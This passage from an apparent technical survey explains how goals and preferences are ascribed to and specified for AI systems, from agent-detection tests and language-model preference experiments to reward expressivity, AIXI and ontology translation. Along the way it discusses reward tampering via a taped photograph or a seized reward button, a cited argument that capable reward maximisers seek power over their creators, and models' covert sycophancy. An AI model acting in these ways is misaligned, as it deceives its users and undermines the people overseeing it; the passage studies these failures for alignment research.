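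The choice of prior can also limit how strongly the evidence favours an agent. Suppose the observer considers every computable device and gives shorter programs more weight. One of these programs can take any goal and compute what an agent with that goal would do, so every agent description has an equivalent device description that is longer only by the length of this program. The odds in favour of an agent can therefore never exceed a fixed limit, however long the observer watches.

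Penalising slow programs weakens this effect, but may make everything look like an agent, because the penalty does not count the computation that agent descriptions use for planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a prior of 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)) for a utility function of length ℓ(u). Dennett's idea does not determine the size of that correction.

Caspar Oesterheld had already applied Bayes' theorem in 2016 to *cellular automata*, grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. In general terms, the probability that a physical process p has the utility function u is

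P(u | p) = P(p | u) · P(u) / P(p)

This extends the question from systems with labelled inputs and outputs to patterns in a simulated physical world. The difficulty is P(p | u), the probability that something with utility function u would produce this process. To compute it, one needs a model of how agents act on their goals, and MacDermott and colleagues note that Oesterheld does not consider specific models of behaviour. If we assume that Ann makes no mistakes, her purchases suggest a love of cake, but if we assume that she is impulsive, they are compatible with a preference for fruit. (A theorem about planners and rewards by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann makes this problem precise.)

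### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that Orseau's method could classify a rock as an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because the method considers only what a system actually does. The paper also points out that a single yes-or-no choice already has such a short description that describing it in terms of a goal could not shorten it.

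"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so by this definition it isn't an agent.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, the probability is 0.3. If the experimenter then starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse learns this over many rounds, a mouse that wants cheese will start heading left. It will also change direction if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

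Let π be the mouse's decision rule, and let m and m′ be two ways in which the world might respond to its moves. The test looks for a case where

P(π | do(m)) ≠ P(π | do(m′)),

with everything else held fixed. The "do" means that the experimenter sets m and doesn't merely observe it. A further experiment separates ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only for the sake of the cheese.

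A shop could run the test on Ann by swapping the contents of two shelves and telling her. If she follows the cake to its new shelf, her choice is directed at cake. If she keeps reaching for the left-hand shelf and takes whatever is there, she is acting out of habit.

By this test, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer adapts. A language model is harder to classify because its weights are also frozen after training, but someone can tell it in a prompt that its actions now have different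 effects.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm correctly identifies agents and their goals under certain assumptions. They assume, for example, that every agent maximises expected utility after every change the experimenter makes, which people often fail to do. The results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal. MacDermott and colleagues add that someone must label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them, and that the test gives only a yes-or-no answer.

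Another failure occurs in *assistance games*, where a human and a machine share one reward function that only the human knows. Kenton and colleagues found that their algorithm assigns all the decisions in such a game to a single agent, so it would not distinguish Ann from an assistant that fully shared her goals.

### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes or no with a number. They measure how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by assuming that it acts at random. For a single decision d with n options in a situation s, their *maximum entropy goal-directedness* is

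MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)],

where π_β chooses d with a probability proportional to exp(β · E[U | d, s]). The parameter β measures how competently the system pursues U. Taking the maximum over β means that a clumsy agent can still count as goal-directed.

Suppose a mouse moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction sets β to log 2, which gives the correct move a probability of 0.8. The score is then

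0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged. A system also scores 0 for anything it cannot influence.

In a simulated grid with a cliff and gusts of wind, the scores fell as the agent acted more randomly. They also fell when MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area, even though the agent still acted optimally. When many policies would reach the goal, reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

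If Ann takes cake over fruit eight times in ten, she also scores 0.19 for a utility function that ranks cake first. She gets the same score for one that ranks fruit first, because β can be negative. The score measures how strongly her choices depend on the difference between cake and fruit, while the sign of β shows which she favours. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could include the sign in the measure, but they leave it out for simplicity.

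The measure avoids the triviality problem only if the utility function covers something other than the system's own actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. If it covers only those actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, provided the class of utility functions is rich enough. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very informative. Another remedy is to penalise complicated utility functions, as Vanessa Kosoy's criterion for agents does.

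The rock in the pipe remains a problem. If someone models its size as a decision with several options, the assumption that the rock aims to stop the water predicts its size perfectly, so the rock gets the maximum score. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like Kenton's might separate true goals from those that happen to fit.

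### Language models that choose consistently

Researchers have tested language models for preferences on a large scale. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed them in pairs to 23 models and asked which the model would prefer, A or B. They put each pair in both orders and fitted a model in which the utility of an outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x):

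P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fitted utilities also had to predict choices that Mazeika and colleagues had not used for fitting, which a utility function built merely to reproduce the observed choices could not do.

The predictions improved as the models became larger. For the largest models, the probability of a preference cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1 percent, whereas coin flips would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time. Larger models also valued lotteries at closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

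Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have value systems that may guide their actions.

Buchanan and Foster found limits to this consistency when they asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models rejected options that were worse in every respect, and their rankings of the rest were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an option to a different place in the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. The models' rankings stayed fairly stable, so these changes affected the choice mainly when a model was close to indifferent.

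### Offering models what they prefer

If these utilities guide behaviour generally, a model should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. In June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*). They first fitted utilities for each model in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The 28 sets of utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and none fell below 0.889.

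They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor had promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each model did each task once for an outcome it ranked highly and once for one it ranked low. Three other language models judged which text was better, without being shown what the sponsor had promised.

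The texts written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of untied comparisons (confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6 percent). None of the 28 model-task combinations showed a reliable improvement. Larger differences in utility did not improve the work, and the models did no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason first made no difference on the essay task.

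The models could have written better. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea for effort, the texts won 76.8 percent of the comparisons, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling a model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2 percent. Promising to fund a harmful cause made the work worse. Those texts won 40.5 percent of comparisons with texts written for a competition with no sponsor, so what the prompt said about the consequences had some effect on the writing.

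The experiment covers only writing and translation, and Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost. A model might also doubt that the sponsor exists. Even so, the results make it hard to infer from GPT-4o's A-or-B answers that it would work harder to save Japanese lives than American ones.

### Making models do what they choose

Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked models about outcomes that their answers would not bring about. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues let 20 models choose between tasks and required them to carry out the one they picked. They define a preference as a stable disposition to choose, which leaves open whether the models have any experiences.

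In one experiment, models chose between doing a task once and doing twice as much of it. Some tasks were tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, like inventing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required equally long outputs, models chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgements. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. An assistant that does this might avoid telling Ann that her diet is unhealthy without saying anything false.

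The models' favourite questions were ones Wang and colleagues had designed to elicit the kind of text models produce when free to write anything. The researchers call this a preference for "leisure". In Orseau's terms, a device description seems to fit about as well: the models choose prompts that lead to text they already tend to produce.

More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Part of this correlation reflects a bias towards whichever option came first or second. When Wang and colleagues excluded six models with a strong bias of this kind, the correlation was −0.60. For choices between professional tasks, the correlation after a similar exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

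### Which criteria the models meet

On Samuelson's account, the models in Wang's study have preferences to the extent that their choices are consistent, and the more capable models' choices mostly are. Mazeika's results also count as evidence of preferences if we treat verbal answers as a kind of choice. The effects of position and of inferior options violate this consistency, just as Ann's choices would if they depended on which snack the shop listed first.

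Kenton's test also applies to these experiments. When a researcher swaps the two options, the answer "A" leads to a different task, so a model that prefers one task has to change its letter to keep choosing it. A model that does this adapts to what its answer leads to, so its choices pass a small version of the test. A model that keeps choosing the same position behaves like Ann when she reaches for the left-hand shelf out of habit.

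Zhou and Ackerman ran a similar test on effort by changing what a good essay would bring about. Essay quality did not follow the models' own rankings of these outcomes, so these models were not writing well to bring about the outcomes they preferred. Quality did respond to harmful causes, but training models to react badly to harmful requests could produce this effect even if the models had no preferences about the consequences.

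On Dennett's account, it can be reasonable to ascribe preferences to a model for some predictions but not others. A utility function helps to predict which of two options a model will choose, but not how well it writes. Someone who wants to know whether Ann's assistant will neglect tedious jobs should therefore watch it do them, as well as asking it to choose.

The mentalist account requires an internal state that causes the choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called *linear probes*, to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and the probes were more accurate for larger models. This shows that the activity contains information about the utilities, but not that this information causes the model's choices. Researchers could test that by altering the activity and checking whether the choices change.

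## What preferences rank: worlds, histories or propositions

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities for described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. Reinforcement learning usually uses something narrower, a number for each step that the learner observes. The difference matters once a machine can influence what it observes. Suppose Ann's assistant has to keep fruit in the bowl on her kitchen table, and a camera shows it the bowl. Its utility function could score each camera image, the whole record of images and orders, or whether there is fruit in the bowl. An assistant that scores only images would rate a photograph of pears taped to the lens as highly as real pears.

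### Rewards for observed steps

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions a preference must meet for this to be true.

One approach starts with a ranking of lotteries over *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions. If the ranking obeys the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, it can be represented by a utility function u over histories. A suitable reward then always exists in a trivial sense, because the reward for each step can be defined as the change in utility from that step. But this reward may depend on the whole history, and standard algorithms need a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step.

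For a Markov reward, the ranking must also satisfy a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Write t·A for the history A with the step t placed in front of it. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

for all histories A and B, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. Placing the same step before two histories may shrink the difference in their value but may not reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when some reward function r and discount γ give

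u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h).

A taste for variety violates the fifth axiom. Suppose Ann wants cake on Tuesday if she had fruit on Monday, and fruit on Tuesday if she had cake on Monday. Her preference between Tuesday's snacks then reverses depending on Monday's snack, and no γ(t) between 0 and 1 can produce that reversal.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already described a task of this kind, in which an agent must take different actions in two states. The proof that no reward expresses it is short. Suppose Mondays and Tuesdays alternate for ever, and the state is only the day of the week. Let m(x) be the total discounted reward from eating x every Monday and n(y) the total from eating y every Tuesday. A policy is then worth m(x) + n(y), and

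[m(fruit) + n(cake)] + [m(cake) + n(fruit)] = [m(fruit) + n(fruit)] + [m(cake) + n(cake)].

The left side adds up the two varied policies, and the right side adds up the two monotonous ones. If both varied policies were better than both monotonous ones, the left side would have to be larger.

Often, no reward function makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, and in nearly all settings some sets had no such reward function. When the environment is known, their algorithm finds such a reward function or reports that none exists.

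Adding memory to the state solves Ann's problem. If Tuesday's state includes what she ate on Monday, the reward for cake can depend on it. *Reward machines*, small automata that run alongside the learner, keep just enough memory to turn a reward that depends on the past into a Markov one, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains.

### Exits, budgets and risks

Other preferences are harder to capture with a reward function because they depend on what is possible. Suppose Ann tells her assistant never to take out a subscription that she couldn't cancel. She wants to be able to cancel, whether or not she ever does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call such tasks *modal* and give the example of an instruction always to be able to return to the start. In a known environment, a designer can penalise every state from which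 there is no way back. But those states differ between environments, and Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function ranks policies correctly in all of them, unless the task did not actually depend on what is possible.

They require a reward function to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one. If the reward function only had to make one chosen deterministic policy the best, a suitable Markov reward would always exist.

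Budgets cause a different problem. Suppose Ann wants to enjoy her evenings as much as possible while spending no more than $10 on average. A pub costs $10 and gives her 5 units of enjoyment, and a restaurant costs $14 and gives her 9. She prefers the pub because the restaurant exceeds her limit. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether she goes out or spends a free evening at home, which gives her 0 units. The pub then costs $5 on average and gives her 2.5 units, while the restaurant costs $7 and gives her 4.5, so she prefers the restaurant. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that such constraints can violate continuity as well. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that when a task combines several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of them.

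A cautious person might also prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. An ordinary learner takes the gamble because its average is 5.5. Economists model caution by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce this transformation for all conceivable histories if the discount factor is at least 0.5. The reason is that any reward that ranks those histories as the original does gives totals that differ from the original totals only in scale and starting point.

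A reward function also ranks every pair of policies. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it therefore cannot represent goals that a person is unable to compare, such as Ann's egg and album.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats rewards as a language whose expressions refer to preferences. On this view, a designer who can't find the right reward for Ann's subscriptions may be using a language that can't express what Ann wants.

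The reward signal also affects what a machine has reason to do. In what Bowling and colleagues call the *subjective* case, the agent's own observations determine the reward, so the photograph on the lens earns full reward. In the *objective* case, a designer observes the world separately and sends the agent the reward. If Ann looks into the bowl and presses a reward button, the photograph no longer works, but wax pears might, and so might taking control of the button. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) cites an argument by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne that a sufficiently capable reward maximiser would seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

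### Utilities over whole histories

Wyeth and Hutter therefore look for a broader class of goals for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers a huge class of environments that programs can describe. It gives each environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest description of ν, and chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run AIXI, but researchers use it to study what an extremely capable agent would do. Wyeth and Hutter replace the total reward with any continuous utility function over histories. Such a function could favor variety in Ann's snacks, since it can take all of them into account at once.

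The change raises a question about AIXI's beliefs. Some of its hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. For instance, a program might give fruit a probability of 0.5 and cake a probability of 0.3 for tomorrow's delivery, and then run for ever without assigning the remaining 0.2. AIXI can't simply discard such programs, because no algorithm can identify them all. For a history x, the missing probability is

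L(x) = ν(x) − Σₐ ν(xa),

where the sum runs over everything that could come next.

L(x) can be read as the probability that the history ends there, which researchers have interpreted as the agent's death. The designer then has to assign utilities to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter propose interpreting L(x) as ignorance instead. The history continues, but the hypothesis does not specify how, so the agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability. They compute the value with a *Choquet integral*, which here equals the expected utility under the worst of these distributions.

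The choice can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action pays 1 at every step. A risky action pays 2, but each time there is an even chance that the predictions stop before it pays. The first payment counts half, the second a quarter, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the risk is worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

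so the agent plays safe. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still pays 1 at each step, because the example has no lower reward. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes the risk. When zero is the lowest possible reward, the two readings agree, since the worst continuation pays nothing, just like death. When rewards can be negative, death may be attractive because it stops the losses, and earlier work by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter found suicidal behaviour in agents whose rewards are all negative.

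Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing predictions tend to coincide with a chance of death, and they acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. One technical advantage of their reading is that, under suitable conditions, a program can approximate the value ever more closely from below. This is not always possible when the missing probability is interpreted as death.

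A utility function over histories lets a designer penalise known forms of tampering, because the history records the assistant's own actions. A history in which the assistant orders tape and covers the lens can have low utility even if every later image shows pears. But if a visitor puts up the photograph, the assistant may receive the same history as it would with real pears, so the utility must be the same. Wyeth and Hutter do not prove that replacing rewards removes the incentive to seek power.

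### Physical worlds and a button

To care about the pears themselves, the assistant needs a utility function that depends on more than its observations. One might define such a function on possible worlds, each a complete physical description of the universe. Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, calls a common version of this view *reductive utility*. It combines three claims:

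- A rational agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe.
- Its preferences correspond to a utility function that assigns a number to each configuration.
- The utility function is computable, so a program that reads the description of a world can work out its utility to any desired accuracy.

If the universe consists of quarks and Ann cares about pears, the function has to identify pears from descriptions of quarks. The third claim is also more restrictive than it looks, because a program that halts has read only a finite part of a world's description, and whatever it did not read can make only a tiny difference to the utility.

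Demski illustrates this with a button that an agent may press on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whenever it happens, and never pressing it is worth −10. Delaying for one more day costs nothing, so the agent can always put it off until tomorrow, but if it does so for ever, it ends up with −10. The utility function is easy to state, but no program can compute it:

1. Describe each world by a string of digits, with a 1 for the day on which the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day.
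2. The program reads the digits in order. If it finds a 1, it can stop and print 10.
3. In the world where the agent never presses the button, the program finds only zeros.
4. However many zeros it has read, the next digit might be a 1, so it can never safely stop and print −10.

A defender of reductive utility could welcome this result, since it excludes a troublesome preference. Demski would rather keep the preference and drop the requirement that a utility function evaluate complete worlds.

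### Values for propositions

The alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their framework, an agent assigns both a probability P and a value V to *propositions*, such as "the delivery brings fruit". If E and F cannot both be true, the value of "E or F" is the average of their values, weighted by their probabilities:

V(E or F) = [P(E)V(E) + P(F)V(F)] / [P(E) + P(F)]

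Suppose Ann gives fruit a probability of 0.2 and a value of 10, and cake a probability of 0.6 and a value of 2. Then "the delivery brings fruit or cake" has a value of

(0.2 × 10 + 0.6 × 2) / (0.2 + 0.6) = 3.2 / 0.8 = 4.

This is closer to 2 than to 10 because cake is three times as likely. Every value here is already an expectation, whereas decision theorists often distinguish the utility of an outcome from the expected utility of an uncertain prospect. The value of "the delivery brings fruit" is an average over pears, apples and everything else the proposition leaves open. Bolker's theorem assumes that one can always divide a proposition further, so the agent never has to evaluate a complete world.

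The theorem starts from a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of propositions and adds two conditions. *Averaging* requires "E or F" to rank between E and F, or level with both if Ann is indifferent between them. *Impartiality* lets us test whether two equally good propositions are equally likely by joining each to a third and comparing the results. Jeffrey admitted that this axiom "is there because we need it".

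These conditions determine beliefs and values less precisely than Savage's theorem does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that two sets of probabilities can fit the same ranking and still disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. For example, suppose Ann gives a failed delivery a probability of 0.2 and a value of −16, and we compare her with another person, Ben.

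| The delivery brings | Ann's P | Ann's V | Ben's P | Ben's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fruit | 0.20 | 10 | 0.30 | 6.67 |
| fruit or cake | 0.80 | 4 | 0.96 | 3.33 |
| cake | 0.60 | 2 | 0.66 | 1.82 |
| cake or nothing | 0.80 | −2.5 | 0.70 | −2.86 |
| fruit or nothing | 0.40 | −3 | 0.34 | −3.53 |
| nothing | 0.20 | −16 | 0.04 | −80 |

Both rank the six propositions in the same order. But Ann thinks fruit and a failed delivery are equally likely, while Ben thinks fruit is more than seven times as likely as a failure and minds a failure far more. An assistant that knew only their rankings could not distinguish Ann from Ben, so it would not know whether to reassure Ann about the shop's reliability. The probabilities become unique if values have no upper or lower limit, or if one adds information such as direct judgements about which of two propositions is more likely.

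Savage obtains unique probabilities by demanding more of the agent. It must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, however absurd. If one of the outcomes is "drinking lemonade in hot weather", it must also have preferences about an act that produces this outcome when the weather is cold. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that an agent should not have to rank what it considers impossible. Jeffrey's framework leaves such cases out. It also lets an agent assign probabilities to propositions about itself, such as "I will order pears", which suits a machine that is part of the world it models. (Choosing the act with the highest V is the rule known as evidential decision theory, but other rules can use the same framework.)

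### The button again

An agent that values propositions can decide whether to press the button without inspecting an infinite future. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1/4 to pressing on the first day, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, and 1/2 to never pressing. The value of its situation is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. If the first day passes without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to 1/3 and the value to −3.3. After a second such day, the probability falls to 1/5 and the value to −6. Pressing the button at once has a value of 10, so the agent presses it. These numbers are easy to compute, even though the utility function over complete worlds isn't computable.

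In a later review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the example works only because its probabilities are convenient. Suppose someone picks a program at random, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. We can easily check any particular day by running the program for n steps. But the probability that the agent ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. The agent therefore can't compute the value of its situation either.

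Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, given how little researchers understand about the computable ones. A utility function like the one for the button is discontinuous, and such functions may have no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which pressing the button for the first time on day t is worth 1 − 1/t and never pressing it is worth nothing. Whichever day the agent picks, the next day would be better. Wyeth and Hutter require utility functions to be continuous to exclude such cases.

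Demski replies that the aim is to avoid ruling out preferences that people might have, and that an agent without an optimal policy could still try to keep its losses within a limit. For harder cases, Demski hopes to use *logical induction*, a method for revising probabilities so that nobody can easily exploit them through bets, even when the agent can't work out all the consequences of what it knows. Such an agent could still put off pressing the button for ever while believing that it would soon press it. Demski regards this as a possible alignment problem that people would have to correct by telling the system to press the button. Demski also concedes that reductive utility need not include computability, and that the post set up a false dichotomy to make several points at once.

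### Pears or a picture of pears

Assigning values to propositions changes the assistant's incentive to tamper with the camera. Suppose "there is fruit in the bowl" is worth 10 to the assistant and its negation 0. If it orders pears, it believes there will be fruit in the bowl with probability 0.9, so ordering is worth 9. If it tapes up the photograph, the camera is certain to show pears, but the probability of real fruit is only 0.2, so taping is worth 2. Deleting its memory of the empty bowl would not help, because it evaluates that act with its current beliefs. A utility function over physical worlds would give the same result. Such an assistant could still have a reason to stop Ann from eating the last pear.

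All this assumes that the assistant's proposition is about fruit. If nobody tampered with the camera during training, "there is fruit in the bowl" and "the camera shows fruit" were always true together, so the training data cannot determine which one the assistant learned to value. Kosoy's main objection to Demski's proposal concerns this ambiguity. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework does not specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, or how observations should change their values. Until someone supplies both, Kosoy considers it at best a hint of a solution.

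Kosoy also thinks designers can keep utility functions. They could define the function in everyday terms such as people and fruit, and the agent could learn physics as a more detailed account of how these things behave. Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is an attempt to make this precise. Demski doubts that any fixed set of terms would capture human values, because people move between incompatible ways of describing the world. For example, an economist may speak of individuals and their satisfaction, and a hippie of good and bad energy. Combining what matters in both descriptions takes philosophical work that may never be finished. Kosoy answers that we shouldn't expect any principle of rationality to reconcile economists with hippies. People's preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and a machine would have to learn how they change.

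## Carrying preferences over to a different model of the world

Ann wants ripe pears, but the assistant that buys them may represent groceries only by barcodes, weights and photographs, and its model may contain nothing that corresponds to "ripe". An agent's *ontology* is the set of objects and variables it uses to describe the world. Ann's preferences use one ontology, and the assistant plans in another. Either ontology can change. The assistant may learn chemistry and begin to describe fruit by its sugars, or Ann may read about farming and start to care about things she had no word for last year. Assigning values to propositions doesn't remove the difficulty, because every proposition uses the terms of some ontology.

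### A corridor with an extra square

When an agent replaces its model of the world, its goal may no longer be defined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines a machine that keeps a region at a certain temperature and represents temperature as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can't tell which states it should prefer. Defining the goal by sensor readings, which stay the same under every model, would avoid the problem, but de Blanc rejects this because a machine might manipulate the readings.

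He looks instead for a translation between the old model and the new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For every action x, a table Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The translation φ maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and the agent values the new state at the expected utility under that distribution. A second translation, φ⁻¹, maps old states to distributions over new ones, though it need not be an exact inverse of φ.

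Good translations let each model do the other's work. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, de Blanc wants

T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ and T₀ˣ ≈ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹

for every action x. The first condition, read from right to left, tells the agent to translate a new state into old terms, predict the effect of the action with the old model, and translate the result back. This should give nearly the same prediction as the new model. The observations should match as well, so A₁ ≈ A₀φ and A₀ ≈ A₁φ⁻¹. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which says how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and picks the two translations with the smallest total.

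In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them in small steps, and the best of ten runs gave this result:

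| New square | Old square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end translates into the right end, so the agent goes where one would expect.

Translation works less well for a goal inside the corridor. Suppose the agent should stand on the old second square, beside a fruit bowl that it can't see. The translated utility is 1 on the new second square and 0.503 on the third. If a step reduces the agent's utility by 0.6, it will stay on the third square, since moving would gain it only 0.497. But the bowl is either beside the third square or it isn't, depending on where the extra square lies, and the structure of the two models doesn't determine that. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly restores it. This is true of the ends of the corridor, but the middle square of the five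 returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, and to each of its neighbours with a higher probability.

De Blanc also requires the translation to ignore the designer's labels for the states. Suppose the old model contains two states, "real pears" and "wax pears", that behave identically in every way the agent can test. Swapping them changes no term in the total, so the method may translate the new state for wax pears into "real pears".

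He calls the method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) studies related maps, which approximately preserve structure, as a way to compare the world models inside neural networks. (Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism is a more general attempt at the same task.)

### Caring about things nobody observes

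A *latent variable* is a quantity in a model that people don't observe directly but that explains what they do observe. For example, Ann sees colours and shapes and infers that there are pears. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes human values as a function of latent variables. Ann may care whether the people who picked her pears are actually well, not just whether she believes they are, even though she will never meet them.

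A machine that adopts Ann's model of the world also adopts her mistakes, but a better model may lack the variables that her utility function needs. Wentworth gives the extreme example of a person who cares about whether ghosts are happy, not just about believing that they are. A machine with a more accurate model, which contains no ghosts, has nothing to make happy.

Observing Ann's choices may not fill the gap, even if she is perfectly rational. She picks the action a with the highest E[U(Z) | a], where Z stands for the latent variables and the probabilities come from her own model. Her choices therefore depend on her estimate of U, and they don't show an observer where that estimate is wrong. They also don't show how much she values things she can't affect, such as the happiness of strangers.

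Training on what Ann can see makes the problem worse. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks a person to rank pictures from possible worlds, in some of which a genocide is quietly taking place. The person misses the genocide in most of the pictures, but gives a low rank to the few that show news reports of mass graves. The AI may learn that the person wants killings kept out of the news.

The same thing could happen with groceries. Suppose 10 percent of one supplier's farms mistreat their pickers, and newspapers report every case. At another supplier, 30 percent of farms do, but newspapers report only one case in ten. If Ann judges the farms by their press coverage, she will see mistreatment at 10 percent of the first supplier's farms and 3 percent of the second's. An assistant trained on her judgements would buy from the second supplier, and more judgements of the same kind would only make it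 more confident in that choice.

The assistant could describe its possible actions and ask Ann to rank those instead. But then she has to predict their consequences herself, with limited time and a model of the world that may lack the necessary terms. Wentworth doubts, for example, that a premodern thinker's model contained anything corresponding to genetic engineering.

A solution would have to specify when a latent variable corresponds to something in the world, or in another agent's model, and to what. A latent variable for ghosts probably corresponds to nothing. One for trees is more likely to correspond to something, since you can learn about other trees by examining one, and even an alien with a very different model could notice that.

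### When a concept must have a translation

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turns this idea about trees into a theorem. For example, X₁ might be everything one could observe about the top layer of a crate of pears, and X₂ everything one could observe about the bottom layer. Ann and the assistant agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. Ann's variable Λ is the ripeness of the crate. The theorem uses two conditions.

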